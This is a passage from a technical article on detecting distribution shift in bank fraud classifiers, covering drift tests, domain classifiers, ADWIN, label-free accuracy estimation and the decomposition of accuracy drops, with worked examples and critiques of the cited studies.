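Their alternative is to set a limit, δ, on how far any category's share may move, and then test whether the change exceeds it. A manager can understand a rule such as "no category may gain or lose more than five percentage points". If shares stay within the limit and each category keeps its own fraud rate, the overall fraud rate can change by at most δ times the sum of the categories' rates. For the two channels above and a limit of five points, that is 0.05 × 0.55%, or about 0.03 percentage points.

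The method requires δ to be no larger than the smallest category's share in the reference data. If a payment method had 1% of the traffic, δ could be at most one percentage point for every category, unless the bank merged that payment method with another.

### Why significance tests keep raising alarms

A significance test checks whether there is any difference at all, and in a large enough sample there nearly always is. With a million payments in each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its training and test sets are supposed to be a random split, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sixes, although the difference did not harm the classifier.

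The tests also assume that cases are independent. One customer may make dozens of payments a month, so a million payments contain less information than one payment from each of a million customers, and the p-values come out too small.

Testing many inputs also causes false alarms. At the 5% level, a bank that tests 400 unchanged inputs every day should expect 20 false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 400 inputs would need a p-value below 0.000125 to raise an alarm. This limits alarms due to chance, but the tests can still flag real changes that are too small to matter.

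Many inputs can shift without a consistent loss of performance. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) looked for real data on which to compare retraining policies, and screened IEEE-CIS, a public collection of 590,000 online payments with 428 features and a 3.5% fraud rate. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 features had shifted at p < 0.001. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result if the payments were independent. But Dasari found no consistent loss of performance when repeating the comparison at different points in time, and rejected the dataset for that reason.

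With about 295,000 payments in each half, a gap of half a percentage point is enough to reach p < 0.001, so many of the 190 changes may have been tiny. Dasari's study does not establish that they were all harmless, because it uses a linear classifier and mainly measures accuracy, which is a poor guide to recall when fraud is rare.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches from an unchanged census dataset with 14 features and comparing each batch with the full data. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm, over five repetitions.

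| Cases per day | PSI (threshold 0.2) | Domain classifier | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The PSI column is consistent with the theory that small samples inflate the index. A bank that computes PSI daily for a small segment, such as one merchant category in one country, could easily get an alarm every day.

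The false-alarm rate in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov column looks too low. If an alarm on any of 14 independent features counted, an uncorrected test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm on about half of the days without a shift. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. Both sets of results may have used a corrected threshold, so the experiment does not show how often an uncorrected test would raise false alarms.

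Correlated inputs make the alarms harder to use because one event sets off many of them. When customers move online, for example, the channel, the kind of authentication and the merchant category all change together. The datasets that Shankar and colleagues studied have tens of thousands of features, many of them correlated. Engineers at the company had to tune the thresholds of an earlier monitoring tool by hand and eventually abandoned the tool.

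Their replacement method groups correlated features and raises an alarm when the summaries of whole groups look unusual. Its alarms were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method. The system is meant to find corrupted data before retraining, so a genuine change in users' habits might count as a false alarm, even though a fraud team would want to know about it.

### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

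A domain classifier replaces hundreds of separate tests with one. The analyst labels every old case 0 and every new case 1, ignores the original labels, and trains a classifier to predict which period a case came from. If the classifier does no better than chance on cases left out of training, it has detected no difference between the periods.

Rabanser and colleagues split both the old and the new data in half, train a classifier on the first halves to tell old from new, and measure its accuracy on the second halves. A binomial test then compares that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing. With 10,000 test cases, an accuracy of 51% is statistically significant, even though the data from the two periods are almost the same. The accuracy is more useful than the test result because it measures the size of the change.

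A classifier trained to distinguish old data from new can detect changes in combinations of inputs. Suppose that in both periods half of all payments are online and half take place at night. In the old data the two are unrelated, but in the new data 80% of online payments and 20% of in-store payments take place at night. Testing each input separately would show no change. A decision tree can learn that online payments at night and in-store payments by day are typical of the new period, reaching 65% accuracy. A logistic regression with only the two inputs would stay at 50%, because it has no term for their combination.

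The analyst has to leave out inputs that reveal the date. Transaction numbers and timestamps separate any two periods perfectly, and account age increases even if nobody changes their behaviour.

Domain classifiers need more data than some simpler tests. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments with artificially altered images, the domain classifier detected 21% of shifts from 100 new images, 51% from 1,000 and 67% from 10,000. The best method applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the output scores of the classifier already in use, and detected 47%, 70% and 79% at the same sample sizes. A bank can easily do the same by testing whether the distribution of its fraud scores has changed. This test misses any change that doesn't alter that distribution. For example, it misses an increase in fraudulent payments that the classifier scores as safe if they replace payments that had the same scores.

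In Singh's experiment, the domain classifier was also less sensitive than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. When Singh gradually increased people's ages by up to 20 years, the test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days and the domain classifier on up to 46%. Changing only one input favours single-input tests like Kolmogorov–Smirnov. The domain classifier was a logistic regression that raised an alarm only when the area under its ROC curve reached 0.6, so a lower threshold would have detected the change on more days.

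The domain classifier can also rank individual cases by how typical they are of the new period. Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting true labels for the highest-ranked cases and checking whether the original classifier gets them right. In their image experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones using labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the new cases. Fraud detection would need more labels, since a hundred labelled payments might include no fraud.

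The ride-hailing company Uber has used a domain classifier in a system for choosing which users to target. *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (Pan, Pham and colleagues, 2020) describes checking new data with the classifier before making any predictions, so that Uber can detect a change without waiting for performance to fall. The classifier's output can also supply importance weights for adapting the model.

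### Ninety-two days of Belgian card payments

The most thorough use of domain classifiers on payments is *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, which covers face-to-face payments with Belgian credit cards on the 92 days from 1 March to 31 May 2015. For each of the 4,186 pairs of days, the researchers trained a random forest of 100 trees to tell which day a payment came from. They trained each forest on 20,000 payments from each day and tested it on another 5,000 from each.

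They used the Matthews correlation coefficient as the distance between two days. It compares true and false positives (TP, FP) with true and false negatives (TN, FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A value of 0 means the forest did no better than guessing, and 1 means it identified the day of every payment correctly. If both days have the same number of payments and the same error rate, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one, so 60% accuracy gives 0.2.

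The researchers then used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every day as its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. They settled on four groups, because the average distance between groups fell steeply as the number of groups rose to four and more slowly after that. The forests had no information about the calendar beyond the payments themselves, but the groups match it almost exactly:

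- ordinary working days
- Saturdays and most Fridays
- Sundays and public holidays, when most shops are closed
- weekdays in the Easter school holidays

The exceptions fall on or just before public holidays. The Thursday before Labour Day and the Wednesday before Ascension Day are grouped with Fridays and Saturdays, as one would expect if people shop before a day when the shops are closed. Easter Monday is grouped with Sundays.

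A monitoring system that compares a Sunday with the preceding Friday will find a real shift every week, but a classifier trained on both weekdays and weekends already has that shift in its training data. School holidays are a greater risk, because a few recent weeks of training data may not include any.

The researchers also tested whether knowing the type of day improves fraud detection. They trained a random forest with and without the type of day as an extra input on seven days of payments, skipped a week to allow for late labels, and tested it on the next seven days. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve.

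| Test week in 2015 | Without day type | With day type |
|---|---|---|
| 16–22 March | 0.190 | 0.175 |
| 23–29 March | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| 30 March–5 April | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| 6–12 April | 0.256 | 0.273 |
| 13–19 April | 0.131 | 0.126 |
| Average | 0.199 | 0.204 |

The average gain is 2.5% of the original value, but performance fell in two of the five weeks. The differences between weeks are far larger than the effect of the new input, so five weeks are too few to establish that it helps. The researchers warn that the gain might disappear with better inputs, such as summaries of each card's history.

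The study's design also made the new input unlikely to help. The two test weeks in April contain school holidays but the corresponding training weeks do not, so the forest could not have learned how fraud differs in school holidays. Training on a year of data would be a fairer test. The study is good evidence that domain classifiers find real changes in customers' behaviour, but weak evidence that knowing about these changes improves a fraud classifier.

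### Airline customers during COVID-19

A test can also identify which customers changed. Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, studied an airline's model for predicting whether a customer would buy extras. The airline trained it on data from March to December 2019. The area under its ROC curve fell from 75% in training to 50% during the pandemic, which is no better than ranking customers at random.

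One study of customer bookings used separate methods to detect changes in P(X) and in P(Y|X). For P(X), it used a subset scan, which first calculates how unusual each new value would have been in the old data, then searches for the group of bookings and features with the most surprising concentration of unusual values. For P(Y|X), it used a causal forest, a collection of decision trees that estimates how an event changed an outcome for different kinds of people. The study used the forest to estimate how the pandemic changed whether customers bought an extra.

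Both methods found shifts in all five features of the bookings from September 2020. Customers more often travelled alone, bought one-way tickets and booked shortly before departure. Flights were shorter, which Garg and colleagues attribute to the airline's choice of routes. The length of stay moved towards zero, but the rise in one-way tickets explains part of this shift, because the data record every one-way ticket as a stay of zero days.

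The causal forest estimates suggested that purchase probabilities had changed as well. If so, reweighting the old bookings could not have fully repaired the model. But this result may reflect a change in inputs rather than a change in what customers do. In a simulation, Garg and colleagues changed only the rate at which customers arrived, yet the forest classed 23% of customers as more likely to buy than before. The forest also needs labelled data from after the shock. They used six months of it, so the method could not have warned the airline in March 2020.

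### Detectors that monitor errors

Some detectors ignore the inputs and monitor the classifier's mistakes. This avoids alarms about harmless changes, but it requires labels.

The best-known is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of recent results, recording 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction, and adjusts the window's length automatically:

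1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Cut the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their error rates. Repeat this for many different cuts.
3. If the two rates differ by more than a limit ε at any cut, report a change and drop the oldest results. Repeat until no cut exceeds the limit.
4. If no cut exceeds the limit, keep everything, so that the window grows.

For parts with n₀ and n₁ results, and n in total, the basic version sets the limit at

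ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here δ is the tolerance you choose for false alarms, unrelated to the limit on category shares above. With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 results in each part, ε is 0.123, so the error rate has to change by more than 12 percentage points for ADWIN to detect it. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 1,000 results, ADWIN needs about 500 new results to detect the change. Smaller changes take longer to detect, because ε shrinks only as the parts grow.

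This method is awkward for fraud because fraud is rare. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a classifier that stops catching fraud raises its overall error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. With the formula above, detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points takes about 25 million payments on each side of the cut. Many implementations use a tighter limit for rare errors, which requires far fewer payments, but it is still better to monitor recall or the precision of alerts than the overall error rate.

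*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared detectors using the errors of three classifiers on simulated data with gradual changes. ADWIN detected changes sooner than CUSUM, an older method that adds up deviations from the normal error rate, but raised false alarms seven to ten times as often.

The ranking of the three detectors depended on the classifier. DDM, which reacts when the error rate rises well above its previous minimum, came first with one classifier and last with another. A bank therefore can't rely on a published ranking and has to test detectors on its own classifier's errors. In the same researchers' larger comparison of ten detectors, gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones.

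Dasari also tried using ADWIN to trigger retraining on the IEEE-CIS payments, with a limited budget. In 51 of 54 trial configurations, ADWIN used up the whole budget on false alarms before the point Dasari had chosen as the start of the drift. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which makes the record of errors very volatile. But these are real payments, so the first half may not have been stable, and some of the alarms may have been responses to bursts of fraud.

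On simulated data, by contrast, ADWIN did not trigger a single retraining in 27 configurations with gradual drift. The classifier in those runs also learned from every new case, which kept its error rate fairly steady and left ADWIN little change to detect.

False alarms do more harm when each one automatically resets the model. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) found that more false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, classifier and detector.

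A rise in errors also does not show what caused it. Iovine and colleagues treat it as the visible sign of a change in P(Y|X), but errors rose in the in-store and online example too, where P(Y|X) stayed the same. A bank can use an error detector to find out that its classifier is doing worse, then test the inputs to help judge whether a new mix of payments is a plausible reason.

Late labels are the main practical obstacle. In Dasari's experiments, each label is assumed to arrive immediately after the prediction. A bank that waits ten days for most labels learns of most errors ten days late, and a lender may wait months. The early labels are mostly for payments the classifier flagged, so the bank learns of false alarms much sooner than missed frauds.

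### Monitoring frauds and alerts separately

Fraud is so rare that fraudsters' behaviour can change completely without noticeably affecting the averages for all payments. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, looked for such changes using SHAP, which divides each of a classifier's scores into contributions from the individual inputs. Wu trained the classifier on the first three months of a synthetic set of card payments and then kept it fixed, so any later change in these contributions came from the data.

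Wu calculated each input's average contribution to the score for each month, then measured the distance between the averages for consecutive months. The average distance was 0.012 for all payments, 0.057 for frauds and 0.043 for the 1% of payments with the highest scores. A chart of all payments would have looked stable even though the reasons for flagging frauds changed from month to month.

The real difference is probably smaller. Wu sampled up to 2,000 payments a month for the overall figure but had only 258 to 592 frauds a month, and small samples vary more. When Wu sampled 1,000 payments, the overall distance was 0.017, and with 5,000 it was 0.009, so much of it seems to be sampling noise. Extrapolating to 400 payments gives about 0.027, which would make the movement for frauds about twice the overall movement instead of nearly five times. The payments are also simulated, so the size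 of the effect may differ at a real bank.

The practical advice to run the tests on the highest-scoring payments as well as on all traffic is still sensible. Wu notes that a bank can study frauds only after their labels arrive, but can see the top 1% of scores at once. The payments in that top 1% change whenever the bank replaces its classifier, so it should rescore the reference period with the new classifier before comparing.

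## Estimating accuracy before the true labels arrive

A bank that detects a change in its classifier's inputs still has to find out whether the classifier has become less accurate, and the labels needed to measure this arrive late. The payment system described earlier needed up to ten days to block most defrauded cards. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives longer delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud labels and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

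Until the true labels arrive, the bank can estimate performance from old labelled cases held out of training and from the inputs and scores of new cases. It can reweight the old errors, add up calibrated scores, or count the cases in which the classifier is confident.

### Weighting old errors to match the new inputs

The bank records 1 for each old case that the classifier got wrong and 0 for each one it got right. It multiplies each result by the case's importance weight, w(x), and averages:

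estimated error = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × errorᵢ

In the earlier example, the mix of in-store and online payments moved from 80:20 to 50:50, so the weights are 50/80 = 0.625 for in-store payments and 50/20 = 2.5 for online ones. Among 10,000 old payments, the classifier raised 40 false alarms in each channel. After weighting, these count as 40 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5 = 125 false alarms, or 12.5 per 1,000 payments, which is the true rate on the new mix. To estimate recall, the bank divides the total weight of the frauds it caught by the total weight of all frauds.

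With hundreds of inputs, the bank has to estimate the weights, usually with a domain classifier. A few heavily weighted cases can dominate the average. Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which weighted estimates were consistently below the true error.

### Using calibrated scores as expected labels

If the scores are calibrated, a payment with a score of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a fraud and 0.1 of a genuine payment. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the sums, which for a bank are:

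- expected frauds caught: the sum of the scores of flagged payments
- expected false alarms: the sum of (1 − score) over flagged payments
- expected missed frauds: the sum of the scores of unflagged payments
- expected genuine payments let through: the sum of (1 − score) over unflagged payments

Suppose four alerts have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The expected number of frauds is the sum of the scores, 2.4, so the expected precision is 2.4/4, or 60%. If the bank also left 1,000 payments unflagged, with an average score of 0.001, it should expect one missed fraud. Its estimated recall is then 2.4/3.4, or 71%.

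The actual precision of four alerts has to be a multiple of 0.25, so it can't be 0.6. If the labels are independent, the standard deviation of the precision is 21 percentage points for these four alerts and 2.1 points for 400 alerts, with 100 at each of the same four scores. Both figures cover only chance variation in the labels and assume that the scores are right.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues derive confidence intervals for a version of this method that estimates accuracy (*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, 2025). In their simulations of covariate shift, this version outperformed more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking varied heavily from case to case.

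### Counting confident cases

Garg and colleagues use the scores in another way, called average thresholded confidence:

1. For each old labelled case, compute the classifier's confidence, which is the larger of the score and one minus the score.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of old cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. If the accuracy was 90%, this is the confidence that 90% of old cases exceed.
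3. Count the share of new cases above the same threshold. If it is 84%, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

The threshold only makes the number of predictions counted as correct match the number that are actually correct on the old data. It doesn't separate correct predictions from wrong ones, so the two numbers may not match on the new data.

In Garg and colleagues' tests on images and text, the average error of the accuracy estimates was mostly below six percentage points, and usually a quarter to half that of earlier methods. The estimates were worse when the new images showed kinds of objects missing from the training data. Across four image collections, the average error was 4 to 10 points for familiar kinds and 7 to 18 points for new ones. A bank would probably have the same problem with a new payment method.

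The method was designed for accuracy, which is of little use when 99.8% of payments are genuine.

### When the scores lose their calibration

Covariate shift can miscalibrate a score that in-store and online payments share. Suppose 1,000 old payments have a score of 0.6. Half are in-store, with a fraud rate of 80%, and half are online, with a rate of 40%, so the overall fraud rate is 60%, which matches the score.

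If online payments later make up 90% of the payments with this score, the fraud rate at this score falls to 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%. The bank still counts each of these payments as 0.6 of a fraud, so it estimates the precision of the four alerts as 0.6, while their expected precision is now (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.44 + 0.2)/4 = 0.56. The gap would be wider if the other scores also overstated the fraud rate.

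Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, repair this by recalibrating the scores with importance weights:

1. Train a domain classifier on old and new inputs, and convert its output into weights for the old cases.
2. Use the weighted old cases to learn how often each score turns out to be fraud.
3. Replace each new score with that frequency, and add up the expected labels as before.

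In the example, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for in-store payments and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for online ones. The 400 in-store frauds and 200 online frauds count as 400 × 0.2 + 200 × 1.8 = 440 out of 1,000, which gives the correct rate of 44%. The bank uses the new scores only for the estimate, so its decisions about payments don't change.

Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy can't exceed the average calibration error that remains on the new data. They apply the same bound to precision, but precision is an average over alerts alone, so the bound should use the average calibration error among alerts. If the bank flags 1% of payments, an average calibration error of 0.1 percentage points over all payments could make the precision estimate wrong by 10 points.

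### Tests on census, credit and subscription data

Białek and colleagues tested the methods with US census data from all 50 states, on five tasks, including predicting income and employment. They trained five kinds of classifier on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 for groups of 2,000 people. After they removed small datasets and classifiers that did worse than chance, 959 combinations of dataset and classifier remained, with 36,557 groups.

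The table gives each method's average error in standard errors. One standard error is the typical chance variation in a measure between samples of 2,000 people. Because of this variation, assuming no change would give an average error of about 0.8 even if a classifier's true performance never changed.

| Method | Accuracy | Area under ROC curve | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
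| Confidence threshold | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Calibrated scores | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Weighted old errors | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Scores recalibrated with weights | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Weighted recalibration was the most accurate, but plain calibrated scores came close on average. The gap was wider in root-mean-square error, which penalises large errors more. For F1, this error was 1.34 with weighted recalibration and 2.12 with plain calibrated scores. The confidence threshold was less accurate than assuming no change in performance on both measures it was not designed to estimate.

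Three of the four researchers work at NannyML, which develops monitoring software. The same method performed best when they tested eight datasets from TableShift, a public benchmark whose shifts are not necessarily covariate shifts. However, the method's error in estimating accuracy rose to 1.52. None of these tests involves an outcome as rare as fraud.

Weighting old errors did much worse in a test with larger shifts. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, 2026) compared ways of computing the weights. Its new method keeps the weights as close to equal as possible while making the weighted old data match the new distribution of each input and of the classifier's predictions. The first test used 292 artificial shifts, created by splitting home-equity credit, income and health datasets on one feature at a time. Weights from a domain classifier gave estimates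 that were off by an average of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 to 1.4 for the new weights.

They then moved classifiers between states and years in the census data. Where the classifier's true error rose by 24 to 34 points, estimates based on a domain classifier were off by an average of 16.7 points, and estimates based on the new weights were off by 5.5. Ordinary weights probably did so well in Białek and colleagues' test because it followed the same state for two years.

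A fault in the data can mislead these methods too. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. When they increased the share of less active users, weighting old cases estimated F1 with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When they instead simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for half of the users, the weighted estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

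The weights were computed as if these users were inactive, although many were still listening and unlikely to leave. A recorded zero no longer reliably meant inactivity, so P(Y|X) was different for the recorded inputs even though the users' behaviour had not changed.

To estimate accuracy after a data fault, Leest and colleagues reproduce the fault in the old data, run the classifier on the result, and compute weights only from inputs that the fault did not affect. On LendingClub loans with simulated missing data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for ordinary weighting and 6.7 for no adjustment. But for F1, making no adjustment gave slightly better estimates than either weighting method. The researchers also knew exactly which faults the data contained, which a lender often would not.

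### Two worlds with the same inputs

All of these methods need an assumption about P(Y|X), and no amount of unlabelled data can replace it. Suppose a bank has 1,000 new alerts with an expected precision of 0.6. If P(Y|X) has not changed, 60% of the alerts are frauds. But if most of the thieves have gone elsewhere and honest customers now make the same kinds of payments, only 10% of the alerts could be frauds, even though the inputs have exactly the same distribution.

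The old labelled data, the new inputs and the scores are the same in both worlds. A method that uses only these must therefore give the same estimate, m, in both. Its errors are |m − 0.6| and |m − 0.1|, and by the triangle inequality

|m − 0.6| + |m − 0.1| ≥ |0.6 − 0.1| = 0.5

The estimate is off by 25 percentage points or more in at least one of the worlds. The same argument applies to the average error of a randomized method.

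*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves a more extreme version, in which a bank's automatic decisions are all correct in one world and all wrong in the other. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions together leave just one possible P(Y|X). Covariate shift with full overlap meets this condition because it rules out world B by assumption.

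The limit also applies to tests that only check whether performance is still acceptable. *Suitability Filter* (2025) estimates the probability that each prediction is correct, then tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. If P(Y|X) has changed without affecting the inputs, the classifier can pass this test while performing badly.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated covariate shift and concept shift in the IEEE-CIS fraud data. Monitoring the inputs and scores detected every shift that changed the inputs, but none that changed only P(Y|X). Solozobov warns that accuracy estimates from calibrated scores are typically too optimistic after a concept shift.

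Leest and colleagues had a similar problem in a 12-week trial on the streaming data, where labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 8, the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled and the classifier's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the fall. Performance fell even without the faults that the researchers had added, and they could not establish why.

### Labelling a small random sample

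The bank can distinguish the two worlds by labelling a few alerts. It draws a random sample and contacts the cardholders immediately instead of waiting for complaints. If 240 of 400 sampled alerts turn out to be frauds, the estimated precision is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.048

or about five percentage points either way. Even 25 alerts would give a margin of 19 points, enough to tell a precision of 60% from one of 10%.

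Recall is much harder to measure, because the bank also has to find frauds among the payments it did not flag. In the example with a 50:50 mix, the classifier misses 10.5 frauds per 10,000 payments, so a random sample of 400 payments would usually contain no missed frauds. Estimating the rate of missed frauds to within a fifth of its value would take about 91,000 labelled payments.

The bank can reduce this number by sampling more heavily where it expects to find missed frauds. For example, it might label one in ten payments just below the alert threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each sampled fraud then counts as 10 frauds in the first group or 1,000 in the second. The estimate is unbiased, but a single fraud found among the low-scoring payments can change it a lot.

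Audits also take staff time away from investigations. Deng simulated random audits on three financial-crime datasets and used the results to decide which payments a bank could approve or block automatically. Running too few audits delayed this automation, but running too many increased the workload.

Labels from an audit also go out of date. To allow for this, Deng raises the upper limit on the error rate by the average age of the labels multiplied by the fastest change in the error rate that the bank considers plausible. If the labels are two weeks old on average and the error rate could rise by one percentage point a week, the bank adds two points to the limit. The bank has to choose that rate of change before it sees the audit results, and unlabelled data can't confirm it.

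A lender can't speed up its labels in this way, because a borrower who will default next year has not done so yet. It can check whether recent borrowers miss their first payments, but a missed payment is a different label from a default, and how well one predicts the other may also have changed.

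## Working out what caused a drop in accuracy

When the labels arrive, the bank can compare its actual errors with those expected from the new mix of payments alone. In the in-store and online example, the classifier raised 8 false alarms per 1,000 payments in training, when 80% of payments were in-store. If the false-alarm rate within each channel stayed the same, a 50:50 mix would produce 12.5. If the bank now counts 16, the change of mix explains 4.5 of the 8 extra false alarms, and the other 3.5 need another explanation.

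*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the general form of this split. If r_old(x) and r_new(x) are the classifier's average errors on inputs x in the two periods, the total change is the sum of two effects:

effect of the new mix = Σₓ r_old(x) × [p_new(x) − p_old(x)]

effect of changed error rates = Σₓ p_new(x) × [r_new(x) − r_old(x)]

Under covariate shift, the effect of changed error rates is zero.

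The unexplained 3.5 false alarms per 1,000 payments may be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000 payments, the standard error of 16 false alarms is about 4, so a gap of 3.5 is within normal random variation. In a sample of 100,000, the standard error falls to 0.4 per 1,000, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

The rest of the drop cannot yet be attributed to concept shift, because the calculation used only one input, the channel. If the other inputs had kept their old distribution within each channel, the new mix of channels would produce 14.2 alerts per 1,000 payments, because a fixed classifier with a fixed threshold always flags the same inputs. Concept shift alone could at worst make all 14.2 false alarms, but the bank counted 16, so the inputs must have changed within at least one channel. The bank needs to repeat the split with all the inputs that the classifier uses.

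The answer also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose in-store payments still cause 5 false alarms per 1,000, while online payments now cause 27 instead of 20. Applying these new rates to the old mix gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 27 = 9.4 per 1,000. By this calculation, changed error rates account for only 1.4 of the increase and the new mix accounts for 6.6. Both orders are valid. Their results differ by 2.1 because that part of the increase occurred only because online payments became both more common and harder to judge.

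### Comparing the periods on inputs they share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing between the old mix and the new one. They compare error rates on a third, artificial mix, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods:

s(x) ∝ p_old(x) × p_new(x) / (p_old(x) + p_new(x))

In the example, this shared mix is 68% in-store and 32% online. The change in error has three parts. E_old, E_new and E_s are averages over the old, new and shared mixes. The example column gives false alarms per 1,000 payments.

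| Part | Formula | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but harder cases | E_s[r_old] − E_old[r_old] | 1.8 | Reweight the old data and refit |
| Concept shift | E_s[r_new − r_old] | 2.2 | Add a missing input, or label enough new data to train a new model |
| Unfamiliar cases | E_new[r_new] − E_s[r_new] | 4.0 | Label more cases of the unfamiliar kind |

The parts add up to the full increase of 8. The same data have given three different figures for concept shift (3.5, 1.4 and 2.2), so anyone who reports such a figure should state the method used to calculate it.

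The parts also need careful reading. In the example, a fifth of the old payments were online, so online payments were hardly unfamiliar, yet half of the increase is attributed to unfamiliar cases. About 1.3 of the 4.0 is there only because online payments became harder to judge. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between familiar and unfamiliar cases can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating both as similar signs of covariate shift.

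To estimate the parts, the bank needs labelled cases from both periods that it did not use to train the classifier:

1. Train a domain classifier to tell old cases from new ones.
2. Weight each old case by the probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. If the two samples differ in size, adjust the probabilities for that.
3. Compute the average error in each period with and without these weights.
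4. Subtract the averages from one another as in the table.

When the domain classifier assigns a case to the correct period with near certainty, that case gets almost no weight. The weights come from probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so a few cases are less likely to dominate the average than they would be with ordinary importance weights.

The calculation requires labels from the new period because r_new(x) is unknown without them. But the bank needs only enough labels to estimate average errors, which is far fewer than it would need to train a new classifier. The labels have to come from a random sample of payments, or one with known selection rates, because labels from investigated alerts would reveal false alarms but not missed frauds.

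The method works for any error measure that is an average over cases. Cai and colleagues note that it does not apply directly to F1. A bank can instead split the change in false alarms per 1,000 payments, then do the same for missed frauds.

### Inputs with no history

Suppose a new payment method makes up a tenth of a bank's current payments and causes many false alarms. The bank has no old error rate for these payments, so it cannot tell whether the classifier would have classified them just as badly a year ago.

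Cai and colleagues attribute all of the accuracy lost on such payments to unfamiliar cases. This is a convention and doesn't show whether P(Y|X) changed. Rare inputs pose the same problem to a lesser degree. The shared mix gives them little weight, so if fraud through a rare payment method doubled, most of the extra errors would be attributed to unfamiliar cases instead of concept shift. If the two periods had no inputs in common, there would be no shared mix and the split would be impossible.

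The bank can report errors on these payments separately, and it needs labels for them whatever the cause.

### Three tests with known causes

Cai and colleagues tried the method on US census data from 2018, using random forests to predict whether people had jobs. They created each problem themselves, so they knew its cause. In one test, they trained a model on data from West Virginia, without information on education, then tested it on data from Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. In the others, they trained on a sample with too many young people and tested on the general population. The three middle columns show the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

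| Training data | Familiar but harder | Concept shift | Unfamiliar | Remedy | Accuracy before and after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, no education data | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61%, 70% |
| Only people up to age 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Too many people up to age 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the old data | 69%, 80% |

The method identified the right type of shift each time. The standard errors were about one percentage point or less, so the concept shift in Maryland was clearly real.

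It was less clear which remedy to choose. When young people were merely over-represented, most of the drop in accuracy was attributed to unfamiliar cases, which would suggest collecting new data, but reweighting still worked. Reweighting costs little to try, so a bank might reasonably test it before paying for labels.

The bank also can't tell from the size of a part of the drop how much accuracy it can recover. The model trained only on young people lost 17 points on the general population, and new data recovered 7. Cai and colleagues expected employment to be easier to predict for young people, most of whom are still in school, so some of the loss was probably unavoidable. Oddly, reweighted old data reached 80% on the general population, while fresh data reached only 73%. The tests may have differed in sample size or other details, so they don't fairly compare the two remedies.

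### How often concept shift is to blame

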